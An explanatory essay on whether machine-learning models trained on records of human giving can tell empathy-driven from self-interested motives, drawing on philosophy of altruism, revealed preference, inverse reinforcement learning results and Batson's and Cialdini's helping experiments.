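# Can models trained on human behaviour tell empathy-driven from self-interested actions?

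## What separates an empathy-driven action from a self-interested one?

Prosocial behaviour is psychologists' term for acts that benefit others, such as helping, sharing, comforting and cooperating. Charities log donations, and laboratories record how volunteers divide money with strangers. Researchers can train a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these records to predict who will give and when. People give both out of concern for others and to gain something for themselves, and whether the model can also identify these motives is a separate question.

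A woman who gives 100 dollars to a neighbour whose kitchen has burned may have any of several motives, and an onlooker would see the same gift in each case. She may feel for him and want him to be able to cook again, a feeling psychologists call empathic concern. Seeing the burned room may upset her, and she may give to stop feeling upset, in which case she acts from personal distress. She may enjoy the act of giving, regardless of how it affects him, a satisfaction economists call warm glow. She may want the street to think well of her, or expect him to lend her money if she needs it. Or he may have driven her to hospital last winter, and she wants to return the kindness. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) lists social pressure and guilt, alongside sympathy and warm glow, as possible motives for donating.

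### What a person wants for its own sake

A motive is the goal that moves a person to act, as distinct from the act and its effects. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, describe it as a force with four features. The person wants some change in the world as she experiences it, and the force draws her toward that change. If a barrier blocks the direct route, she looks for another. The force ends once she reaches the goal.

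Batson and Shaw call a motive altruistic when its ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, and egoistic when its ultimate goal is to increase one's own. "Self-interested" means "egoistic" in this sense, and it covers relief, pleasure and reputation as well as money. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is wanted as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place for one is a bar on Main Street, and so wants to go to Main Street. The trip is an instrumental goal, and a chain of such goals must end in an ultimate one.

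The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose an insurer pays for the whole kitchen an hour before the woman knocks on the door. If she wanted her neighbour to be able to cook, she no longer has a reason to give, but if she wanted the good opinion of others on the street, the insurer's payment doesn't get it for her. Batson and Shaw use this reasoning to work out what, besides helping, would achieve each goal. Someone who fears blame can help, let another person help, or find a good excuse. Someone who wants to relieve their own distress can also walk away. A person who wants praise has to do the helping herself, though a failed attempt may earn as much praise as a successful one. Someone moved by empathic concern needs the help to work, hardly minds who provides it, and achieves nothing by walking away. Batson and his colleagues built their experiments on these differences.

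Batson and Shaw argue that even if reaching a goal always brings pleasure, pleasure need not always be the goal. They are replying to an old objection to the whole distinction, which is that anyone who gets what she wants is pleased, so a woman who helps her neighbour must be after her own pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives an example that is hard to square with this objection. A parent sets money aside so that the children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will not be there to enjoy their prosperity and cannot even be confident that it will come, so the hope of later satisfaction explains very little.

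Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues (2022), in *The bright and dark sides of egoism*, class a gift as egoistic when the giver makes it for the warm glow she expects to feel. This does not cover a giver who feels the glow without having sought it, but an observer cannot tell the two givers apart by their smiles afterwards. A person may want both to see her friend's suffering end and to be the one who ends it, and philosophers disagree about whether the second wish is self-interested.

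The size of the giver's sacrifice is a poor guide to motive. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man too ill to use his theatre ticket phones the box office so that a stranger can have the seat. He loses nothing, but his motive may still be purely altruistic. Batson and Shaw add that the glory of a heroic act can grow with the sacrifice it requires, so a large sacrifice does not rule out self-interest.

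Every motive could ultimately be self-interested. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, egoists hold that all of our ultimate desires are egoistic, while their opponents hold that some are altruistic. One exception would therefore refute egoism. If the egoists are right, however, no action is empathy-driven in the sense intended here, and a program that sorts gifts into empathy-driven and self-interested ones only separates one kind of self-interest from another.

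### Why the two labels are not exact opposites

"Empathy" names several different things, and only some of them are directed at another person's welfare. Batson (2009) observes in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* that imagining how another person thinks is a skill a chess player or a negotiator uses to win. People also have two main emotional responses to someone in need. Batson and Shaw list sympathetic, compassionate, warm, softhearted and tender under empathic concern, and anxious, upset, disturbed and perturbed under personal distress. Empathic concern is directed at the other person's welfare, while personal distress is the onlooker's own discomfort, and she may help simply to end it. Both begin with the sight of another's trouble, so a person could fairly call a gift made from distress "driven by empathy" although its ultimate goal is the giver's own relief.

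Replying to Batson's essay, the primatologist Frans de Waal argued that the two cannot be separated so firmly, because empathy is almost always directed at self and other together. In his view, identifying with someone makes their situation partly one's own, and whose welfare is at stake becomes secondary. Batson answered that one can feel *for* someone without feeling *as* that person feels. For example, one can be concerned for an accident victim who is unconscious and feels nothing. This shows that concern can occur without shared feeling, but not how often it does, and the frequency matters for anyone labelling thousands of ordinary gifts. In the same exchange, the psychologist Eric Stocks thought that the two men were describing different phenomena. On his account, a person who catches another's unpleasant emotion has a self-interested reason to help when there is no easier way to get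 rid of it.

Donations after a disaster suggest how the balance of motives can shift. Weiß and colleagues cite a finding that immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, donors most often named personal distress as their motive, while a year later they most often named the wish to relieve others' suffering. The same review warns that people's accounts of their own motives lean toward whatever sounds good. That bias should favour the kinder answer, so the early reports of distress are perhaps more believable than the later reports of wanting to help.

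Reciprocity fits neither label neatly. In *Fairness and Retaliation*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) distinguish it from cooperation in the hope of future gain, because people repay kindness even when doing so leaves them worse off and the recipient is a complete stranger from whom they can expect nothing more. They also distinguish it from altruism, which they treat as unconditional kindness. The woman who expects a loan in return is acting for a future benefit, whereas the woman who remembers the drive to hospital is responding to a past kindness. The second woman's ultimate goal is still unclear. She may want to stop feeling indebted, which is self-interest. She may want to uphold the principle that people ought to return favours. Or his kindness may have led her to care about him, in which case she gives for his sake.

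Other goals besides upholding a principle also fall outside both labels. Batson allows for motives directed at the welfare of a whole group. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, describe a volunteer who joins the fight against a community's enemy for the adventure and protects the community along the way. They also say that a helpful reflex is neither selfish nor altruistic, because it has no goal.

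Piccinini and Schulz also point out that the origin of a desire can differ from its object. Parents who praise a child for kindness may raise an adult who wants other people to do well for their own sake. Although she acquired this desire through reward, she is altruistic by the definition in terms of ultimate goals, because her ultimate goal is other people's welfare.

### Mixtures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "self-interested" and "altruistic" as opposites when they describe a motive, but notes that one act can come from both kinds of motive at once. Its example is a driver who slows down near playing children because she does not want to hurt them and also does not want to be prosecuted. Batson and Shaw agree, and they expect mixed motives to be common because situations that arouse empathic concern also tend to cause distress and raise the prospect of praise or blame.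 They say that when the goals are compatible, the strengths of the motives should add up.

Economists have built such mixtures into their theories. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole treat a prosocial act as the product of three motivations that nobody can observe directly: how much a person values the cause, the material reward, and the reputation she stands to gain. They note that typically fewer than 1 percent of donations are anonymous. This suggests that reputation partly motivates many gifts, although some named donors must have left their names only because the form asked for them.

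If motives mix, the correct answer for a given gift may be a set of proportions, such as 60 percent concern and 40 percent reputation, rather than a single category. But proportions don't show whether the person would have given without one of the motives. Suppose that motives and costs could be measured on one scale, and that a person gives when her combined motives outweigh the cost. One donor has concern of 6, a wish for reputation of 4, and a cost of 3, so either motive alone would have been enough. Another has concern of 3, a wish for reputation of 2, and a cost of 4, so she gives only because the two combine. Both are 60–40 mixtures, but only the first donor would still give without an audience. Anyone who asks a model for proportions therefore has to specify whether they mean the relative strength of the motives or what would have happened without each one.

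### What a learned model is

A learned model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a description of a case into an answer. To build one, a researcher collects training examples. Suppose she has records of 10,000 people who each had the chance to give money to a neighbour in need. For each person she writes down features, the facts the model will receive as input: how much money the person had, how serious the need was, whether anyone was watching, and whether the neighbour had once done the person a favour. She also records a label, the answer she counts as correct, which here is "gave" or "did not give".

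Training begins with largely arbitrary parameters. The program computes answers for some of the examples, compares them with the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The researcher then tests the trained model on people whose records she held back, because a model can memorise its training examples and still fail on anyone new. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are first trained in much the same way, with the words so far as the features and the next word as the label.

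A model can use only the information in its features. If nobody recorded whether onlookers were present, and no other feature stands in for their presence, the model cannot learn how they influenced the action. The labels matter just as much, because training pushes the model only to agree with them, even where they are mistaken. A camera can show that someone gave, but somebody has to decide whether to label the act "gave out of concern for him", based on the giver's own account, an observer's judgement or the conditions an experimenter arranged. The giver's account is unreliable because, as Batson and Shaw point out, people can be altruistically motivated without knowing it and can believe themselves altruistic when they are not.

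### Three tasks

People who say that a model "understands why someone gave" may mean any of three things. The least demanding is that the model can predict from the given features whether a person will hand over the money. It can do this using any regularity that works. If people in a town give more when neighbours are watching, the model can use that pattern without representing anything about shame or praise.

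Another task is to estimate how much weight a person gives to others. The usual device is a number, written λ and known as the altruism weight, by which the analyst multiplies the other person's gain before adding it to the actor's own:

value of an option = own gain + λ × other's gain

A person with λ = 0.5 values each dollar the recipient gains at half a dollar of her own. She will give up 1 dollar if the recipient gains 3, but not if the recipient gains only 1.50. Her switching point is 2 dollars. An analyst who observes enough such choices can find that point and calculate λ from it. λ measures how she weighs her money against someone else's, but not why she weighs it that way. A donor who cares about the recipient and a donor who hopes to impress an employer with the good she has done could both switch at 2 dollars.

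Naming the ultimate goal means saying which of those two donors she is. Social scientists already use "altruism" in senses close to these divisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one usage that considers only costs and benefits, not psychology, and another in which an action is altruistic if it results from a preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself. The second usage includes people who hold that preference only because they expect pleasure or profit from it. Philosophers instead require an ultimate desire for the other person's good.

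Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A model could name the woman's goal correctly and still fail to predict her gift. Batson and Shaw note that a motive may lead to many different acts or to none, depending on what options the person has and what else she wants. The woman may care a great deal about the neighbour and his kitchen but give little because she has rent to pay on Friday.

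## Why can the same action fit several motives?

If an onlooker sees a woman give her neighbour 100 dollars and cannot tell why, the woman's motive is underdetermined, meaning that what the onlooker saw fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. This happens when one act serves several goals in the same situation.

### Three donors who each give 2 dollars

Suppose a donor has 10 dollars and may give any part of it, g, to a stranger who has nothing. The neighbours are watching. Three people might weigh the choice in these ways:

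- The altruist maximises ln(10 − g) + 0.25 ln(recipient's total).
- The warm-glow giver maximises ln(10 − g) + 0.25 ln(g).
- The reputation seeker maximises ln(10 − g) + 0.25 ln(g) when someone is watching, and only ln(10 − g) otherwise.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as an amount grows, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. The 0.25 sets the weight of the second term relative to the money the donor keeps.

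The stranger starts with nothing and nobody else gives him anything, so his total is g. The altruist's formula therefore turns into the warm-glow giver's, and while the neighbours watch, the reputation seeker's is the same again. To find the best gift, consider what one more cent does. The slope of ln(x) is 1/x, so giving slightly more lowers the first term at a rate of 1/(10 − g) and raises the second at a rate of 0.25/g. The donor should stop where the two rates are equal:

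1/(10 − g) = 0.25/g, so g = 0.25 × (10 − g), so g = 2

A gift of 2 dollars scores about 2.25, against 2.20 for 1 dollar and 2.22 for 3 dollars. All three donors give 2.

More records of this situation would not help distinguish the motives. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the donor is an altruist with probability 50 percent, a warm-glow giver with 30 percent and a reputation seeker with 20 percent. She applies Bayes's rule by multiplying each probability by the chance that such a donor would give what this one gave, then rescaling. The three chances are equal, so her probabilities stay the same, even after 10,000 gifts. Donors' mistakes would not help either. If donors sometimes miss the best amount, and do so more often when another amount scores nearly as well, all three types will make the same mistakes equally often, because their formulas agree on every amount, not just the best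 one.

The records are enough to calculate the ratio of the gift to the money kept, 0.25, but not to determine what it measures. For the altruist, it is an altruism weight, and for the other two, it is how much they value giving or being well thought of.

Changing the circumstances does not always reveal the motive either. With 20 dollars to divide, each of the three gives 4. They give different amounts only when the change matters to one of them and not to the others, such as a change in the stranger's other income or in whether the neighbours are present.

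### What revealed preference does and does not claim

Economists have long studied choices without asking about motives. Paul Samuelson's *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948) derives a consumer's preferences from what she buys. If she picks one option when she could have had another, she reveals that she prefers the one she picked. A donor who keeps 8 dollars and gives 2, when she could have kept 9 and given 1, reveals a preference for the 8–2 split. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so she should not pick 9–1 on another day when 8–2 is also available. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can write a utility function, a formula that always gives her chosen option the highest score, and use it to predict what she will do with a different budget.

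In Samuelson's theory, she chooses *as if* she were maximising this function. She need not calculate anything or be selfish, and the terms of the function need not describe her motives. On a strict reading, "prefers" means little more than "would choose", so the altruist, the warm-glow giver and the reputation seeker all reveal the same preference for 8–2. A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense may wrongly conclude that a donor who "prefers" the stranger to have 2 dollars must care about him.

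The economist also has to decide what counts as an option. Suppose a reputation seeker gives 2 dollars when others can see her and nothing when she is alone. Her choices look inconsistent if the economist treats a split in public and the same split in private as one option, but consistent if he treats them as two. He can't work out which description is right from her choices alone, because it depends on whether she cares about being seen, and he set out not to ask about that.

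### Wants, beliefs and skill

The three donors knew their situation and were good at getting what they wanted, but real people may misread their situation or plan badly. An altruist who is convinced that the collector will pocket the money keeps all 10 dollars, as someone who cares only about money would. A reputation seeker who thinks a dead security camera is working gives 2 dollars in an empty room and looks like an altruist. Another altruist means to give tomorrow and forgets. A person's actions depend on what she wants, what she believes and how well she plans, so an observer who is wrong about her beliefs or her planning may also be wrong about her motive.

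In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from her actions. In one example, a simulated person looking for lunch takes a long way round a small grid of streets to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding the donut store, which she knows would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Both explanations fit the same path, and when the researchers asked people to explain it, some offered the first and others the second.

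In another test the walker chose the donut store twice and the vegetarian cafe once. A model that treats people as rational apart from random error infers that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed. With a margin of 7 points, the human figure is hard to tell from an even split. The walker was also simulated, so the agreement shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either is right about real diners. Still, the test clearly illustrates that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one. Evans and colleagues also mention a smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict her next cigarette very well and be wrong about what she values.

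Beliefs are hidden too, so an observer cannot simply work out what a person believes and then infer what she wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as something that its behaviour only partly reveals. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) also conclude that, without further restrictions, a person's choices are not enough to determine her rewards, her beliefs and how much she discounts the future together.

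### Every reward function fits every behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves how far this ambiguity goes. The paper considers an observer who already knows a person's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. It divides the policy into a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and represents what she wants. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of her skill, errors and biases. The observer has to infer both from the policy.

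Behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's motive, because any reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores reward functions and always produces that behaviour. A donor who gives a stranger 2 dollars may want him to do well and be good at getting what she wants. She may want nothing and give by rote, or want only to do whatever she does. She may even want the stranger to go hungry but always choose the action that defeats that aim. A more plausible possibility is that she wants only money and always overestimates how much her generosity will earn her.

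Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two theories that fit the facts, does not rule out the odder of these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But one can add a short instruction to that description to build the pair in which the donor gives by rote, or the one in which the donor wants only to do what they do. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fit. Adding two minus signs to the sensible explanation, one to the reward function and one to the planner, gives the explanation in which the donor wants the stranger hungry.

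The rest of the argument is less secure, because Occam's razor misleads only if the sensible explanation is noticeably longer than its odd rivals, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation would have to contain the size of every human bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational. But human behaviour is also very complicated, and the shortest description of it may well be in terms of what people want and how they go wrong, so the sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest available. Physics also has trivial explanations, for instance that there are no laws and the whole history of the universe was written into its first moment, and few physicists conclude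 from this that simplicity is a bad guide.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the one with two minus signs, because a program that minimises a number is as short as one that maximises it. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to think that the person wants to help the stranger and acts competently, rather than that they want to harm the stranger and choose so badly that they help.

Preferring the simpler explanation does help in ordinary life. A man may say he cares about the poor but give only at galas and never ask what the charity does with the money. He might care but be lazy, forgetful and shy of giving in private, or he might want to look generous. The second explanation needs far fewer extra assumptions. But anyone who reasons this way assumes that the man mostly knows how to get what he wants.

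Motives can therefore be underdetermined by the data at hand or, more strongly, by all possible behavioural data. Records of watched gifts to penniless strangers cannot distinguish the three donors' motives, but records of other gifts could. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has every possible piece of behaviour, so only an assumption can settle what the donor wants. The proof does not cover brain recordings, but anyone using them would still have to make an assumption about which brain states count as wanting.

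### What modest assumptions restore

People regularly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is sensible. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest.

Economists already work this way. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. This assumption let the researchers infer from the direction of the serves what the players believed about their chances. Researchers can also assume that people's expectations match the true odds, and then infer what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also warn that a model built on a false assumption about rewards can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

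In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a mild assumption helps a program infer rewards from behaviour. They simulated twelve agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to temptation. From 8,000 demonstrations, the program had to infer both how an agent planned and which rewards it was pursuing. To score these inferences, the researchers had a good planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected.

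| What the program assumed | Share of possible reward, average |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent's competence | 2.6% |
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The agent is rational apart from random error | 79.7% |
| The agent is close to rational, details to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing about competence, but the rewards in 7,000 of the tasks are known | 89.5% |

The program that assumed nothing was nevertheless the best predictor, but its accuracy was no sign that it had found the agent's goal. When the agent was perfectly rational, this program correctly predicted 72.4 percent of its moves on grids with new walls. The program that assumed near-rationality predicted only 63.6 percent, yet it recovered far more of the reward. The score of 2.6 percent was also identical for all twelve agents. This suggests that the program that assumed nothing had learned to predict moves without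 using the rewards it inferred, much like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

These agents were simulated, and the program could rely on each one having the same bias in every task, an assumption Shah and colleagues call very strong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly treating a systematically biased person as merely error-prone could be worse than drawing no inference at all. But when they modelled the bias correctly, the person's behaviour could reveal more about what she wanted than a perfectly rational person's would.

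If we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want, we can rule out the donor who feeds a stranger while wishing him hungry, and the donor who earns less than she expects from every gift. The altruist, the warm-glow giver and the reputation seeker all remain possible, because giving gets each of them what they want. To tell these three apart, a researcher needs a situation in which their goals would lead them to give different gifts.

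### Wanting another's welfare only for the pleasure

One donor is harder to tell from the altruist than any of these. She wants the stranger to do well, but only because his doing well will please her. Unlike the warm-glow giver, she cares how much he ends up with, because her pleasure depends on it. Suppose her pleasure is worth 0.25 ln(what she believes the stranger has). As long as her beliefs are accurate, she makes the same choice as the altruist, whatever the stakes, whoever is watching and however much the stranger had to begin with. Psychological hedonism is the view that everyone is ultimately like her, and it is the form of psychological egoism that has proved hardest to refute.

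Her formula contains a belief where the altruist's contains a fact, and a thought experiment can distinguish the two. In it, she chooses between two outcomes. Either the stranger gets 2 dollars but she believes he got nothing, or he gets nothing but a harmless pill makes her believe for the rest of her life that he got 2 dollars. Someone who wants the pleasure should take the pill, and an altruist should refuse it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device from 1974 that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions, poses a similar choice, and many people say they would not plug in.

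In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson deny that such refusals refute hedonism. A hedonist can say that the thought of plugging in is unpleasant, so refusing is the more pleasant choice at the moment of decision. Our donor might likewise turn down the pill because she would feel dreadful while reaching for it. Even the parent who will not live to see the children prosper may save for the comfort of thinking about them now.

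This defence changes the hypothesis. The original version concerned future pleasure, and the pill could count against it, so it was underdetermined only by the data at hand. The new version concerns how the donor feels while choosing, and she always feels best about whichever option an altruist would pick. No choice she could make would count against that, so it is underdetermined by all possible behaviour. The defender can now predict her choices only by first working out what an altruist would do. No collection of recorded acts could train a model to tell this donor from an altruist.

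If the thought of a hungry stranger hurts someone, it seems she must care about him. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued similarly that pleasure comes from getting something one already wanted, such as food. Sober and Wilson reply that this is inconclusive, because she may have wanted the thing only as a means to pleasure.

Since Sober and Wilson think that neither behaviour nor philosophical argument has settled the question, they turn to evolution. Natural selection favours parents who help when their child is in danger. An altruistic parent notices the danger, wants the child safe and helps. A purely hedonistic parent notices the danger, feels bad, believes that helping will end the bad feeling and helps. The hedonistic parent's response depends on extra steps, each of which can fail. She may not feel bad enough, or she may find an easier way to feel better. If both designs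 were available and required similar resources, selection should have favoured parents with at least some ultimate desires for their children's welfare.

In their chapter *Altruism* in *The Moral Psychology Handbook* (2010), Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reply that the extra links need not be weak. Evolution could have built in the belief that helping one's child brings relief, and made it immune to contrary evidence. A hedonistic parent with this belief would be as dependable as an altruistic one. The reply seems sound to me, but it doesn't show that evolution actually made us hedonists.

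Piccinini and Schulz offer another evolutionary argument. Whether helping benefits the helper depends on factors such as how closely the two are related, how likely the other is to repay, and who punishes those who refuse. An animal often lacks the information and brainpower to work this out, so it does better with a plain desire to help in certain circumstances. This is evidence against the view that helpers calculate their own advantage. It is weaker evidence against hedonism, because a hedonist only has to consult her feelings.

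Piccinini and Schulz report that Wilson later argued that the psychological mechanisms are too hard to identify and that researchers should study only helping behaviour. Stich, Doris and Roedder are more hopeful. They do not think experiments have excluded every form of egoism, but they credit Batson and his colleagues with making real progress by testing self-interested goals one at a time, beginning with the wish to escape one's own distress.

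## Have experiments on helping separated empathy from self-interest?

Batson's experiments test his empathy-altruism hypothesis, the claim that empathic concern for a person in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. According to Batson and Shaw, people feel this concern when they notice the need and imagine how it affects the person. The concern is stronger when the need is greater or the onlooker is more attached to the person, and stronger concern produces a stronger motive. The hypothesis can be true even if most help is not altruistic and no help is purely altruistic.

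The insurer paid for the burned kitchen before the woman gave her gift, so one possible goal of the gift had already been met. Batson's experiments create this kind of situation deliberately. The experimenter lists the benefits a helper might want, then lets some participants have one of them without helping. If people high in empathy then stop helping, they were helping to get that benefit, but if they continue, they must have had another goal.

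### Elaine and the electric shocks

The first benefit Batson tested was relief from one's own distress. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues had 44 women from an introductory psychology course watch another student, Elaine, on what they believed was live television but was actually a videotape of an actress. Elaine was due to receive electric shocks in up to ten trials, and she reacted badly from the start. After the second trial, she explained that a horse had once thrown her onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

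The researchers varied how much empathy the women felt and how easily they could escape. To raise or lower empathy, they showed each woman a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with values and interests either much like the woman's own or very different. To make escape easy or hard, they told half the women that they would watch only the first two trials and the other half that they would watch all ten. A woman who refused to help could therefore stop watching if escape was easy, but would have to watch the remaining trials if it was hard.

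| Group | Prediction if empathy works through distress relief | Prediction if empathy produces concern for Elaine | Women who took Elaine's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Little help | Little help | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Low empathy, hard escape | Much help | Much help | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| High empathy, easy escape | Little help | Much help | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| High empathy, hard escape | Much help | Much help | 9 of 11 (82%) |

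The two accounts make different predictions only for women who feel empathy and are free to leave. Ten of the eleven women in that group stayed to help, compared with two of the eleven who were free to leave but felt less empathy. If empathy made no difference when escape was easy, a difference this large would occur in only about two in a thousand experiments. The hypothesis also predicts that women high in empathy will help about as often whether or not they can leave. The evidence for this is weaker, because a moderate drop could easily go undetected in groups of eleven.

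Similarity may also do more than raise empathy, since people tend to like those who resemble them. A second experiment in the same paper, with 48 women, raised empathy another way. Each woman took a harmless capsule before watching Elaine. Experimenters told some women that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they attributed their tender feelings to the capsule and saw distress as their real reaction to Elaine. They told others that it would make them uneasy, so those women attributed their distress to the capsule and saw concern as their real reaction. Among women who thought they mainly felt distress, 4 of 12 helped when escape was easy and 9 of 12 when it was hard. Among those who thought they mainly felt concern, 10 of 12 helped when escape was easy and 7 of 12 when it was hard.

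Toi and Batson (1982) used a similar design in a more ordinary situation. Their 84 participants heard an interview with Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and needed someone to go through lecture notes with her. The researchers told half the listeners to stay objective and half to imagine how Carol felt. Escape was easy if Carol would be studying at home and hard if she would be back in the listener's class the next week. Among those told to stay objective, 33 percent offered help when escape was easy and 76 percent when it was hard. Among those told to imagine her feelings, 71 percent offered help when escape was easy and 81 percent when it was hard.

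Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments with this design all showed the same pattern, though the three papers they cite come from Batson's own group. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a 1983 experiment of this kind in which participants who had to keep watching were more likely to help if they felt distress than if they felt empathy. So the most helpful people in a set of records may be the ones who most want to stop feeling bad.

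In the same 1983 series, the researchers told some participants that the shocks would be clearly painful. Participants who reported mainly empathy now tended to leave when they could. Batson argues that fear for oneself can override an altruistic motive, which is plausible and which his theory allows for. But if the hypothesis is compatible with both staying and leaving, only the experiments in which helping requires little sacrifice test it.

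The escape in these experiments is also only physical. A woman who leaves the room may expect to keep worrying about Elaine, and empathy may make her expect it more. She may therefore take the shocks to spare herself that worry, even when leaving is easy. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?* by telling some participants that a training session would soon remove their memory of the person in need, and others that it would preserve the memory. Participants high in empathy still helped when they expected to forget. The result depends on participants having believed in the training, but it answers the objection much better than experiments that offer only physical escape.

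### Blame, guilt and praise

People who feel empathy for someone in need may help only to avoid being judged badly for not helping. If so, empathy should increase helping only when others will know whether they helped. Batson and Shaw describe two experiments by Fultz and colleagues (1986) in which women could spend time with a lonely student. Some believed that the student and the experimenter would learn of a refusal. Others heard about the student and the chance to help from two apparently unconnected sources, and believed that nobody would know if they refused. Women high in empathy helped more than women low in empathy even when they believed a refusal would stay secret.

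People who secretly refuse to help can still feel guilty. To test whether people help to avoid guilt, Batson and colleagues (1988) gave them excuses not to help, assuming that most people blame themselves only when they cannot avoid it. In one study, participants could pledge time to help a young woman on a form that showed how seven earlier students had responded. Participants low in empathy pledged less often when only two of those students had pledged than when five had. Participants high in empathy pledged at a high rate in both cases.

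Another experiment gave people a subtler excuse not to help, by letting them fail a test. Participants who volunteered to take another student's shocks first had to qualify on a task, and the researchers said either that most students met the standard or that most missed it. Someone who only wanted a clear conscience would be expected to volunteer when the standard was hard and then not try. Participants low in empathy did perform worse when the standard was hard, while those high in empathy performed better. Effort is more convincing evidence here than an offer of help, because participants could have made a half-hearted attempt without harming their reputation or self-respect.

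Batson and Shaw admit that if people felt guilty automatically, no excuse could remove the feeling, but they think few people are like that. The behaviour of the participants low in empathy shows that the excuses worked on some people. They may have worked less well on participants high in empathy, who may find it harder to excuse themselves because they feel for the victim. The qualifying task is less open to this objection, though someone who would feel guilty for not trying would also try.

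Batson and colleagues tested whether people help for praise or pride. Someone who wants these rewards should be disappointed to lose the chance to help, because only the helper earns them. The researchers told participants that they would be able to spare another student some shocks, then told half of them that they would not get to help after all. By chance, the student was sometimes spared anyway. Participants high in empathy felt better whenever the student was spared, whether or not they had helped, and missing the chance to help did not spoil their mood.

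Another study examined what people were thinking about while they decided whether to help a student who was raising her brother and sister after their parents died. Participants named the ink colour of words, which takes longer when a word relates to something they are already thinking about. Among those high in empathy, people who were slower on words such as "needy" and "tragic" helped more, but slowness on "praise" or "guilt" was not linked to more helping. This is weaker evidence than the mood study, because a person who hoped for praise would still have to think about the victim to earn it.

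These results don't rule out a special case of the pleasure hypothesis, in which the helper wants the pleasure of seeing the victim recover, because she too would be glad if somebody else solved the problem. K. D. Smith and colleagues (1989) reasoned that such a person would lose interest in helping if she expected never to hear how things turned out. Empathy increased helping whether or not participants expected to hear, but the researchers set that result aside because a check on their empathy treatment had failed. A reanalysis based on participants' reported feelings favoured the pleasure account. Batson and Shaw don't trust either result very much.

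Batson's group then offered people the chance to hear a second interview with the person in need, after telling them that the chance of real improvement by then was 20, 50 or 80 percent. People who wanted to share in her joy should have chosen the interview more often as the chance of improvement rose. Participants high in empathy chose it more often overall than the others did, but their interest did not rise steadily with the chance of improvement. This suggests that they were not simply seeking to share in her joy, although listening to an interview is quite different from helping.

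### Cialdini's case for sadness

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, proposed a different self-interested explanation, known as negative-state relief. He argued that feeling for a victim makes people sad, and that they help to feel better because most adults have learned that helping cheers them up. If so, any other pleasant event would relieve the sadness just as well. The escape design cannot rule this out, because the sadness may last after the victim is out of sight.

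In *Empathy-Based Helping*, Cialdini, Schaller and colleagues (1987) tested whether people who feel empathy help in order to improve their own mood. In one experiment, some participants unexpectedly received money or praise between hearing about the victim and getting the chance to help. Empathy no longer increased their helping. In the other, participants took a fake drug that they were told would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would believe helping could not improve it. Those high in empathy then offered less help, as one would expect if they had been helping to feel better.

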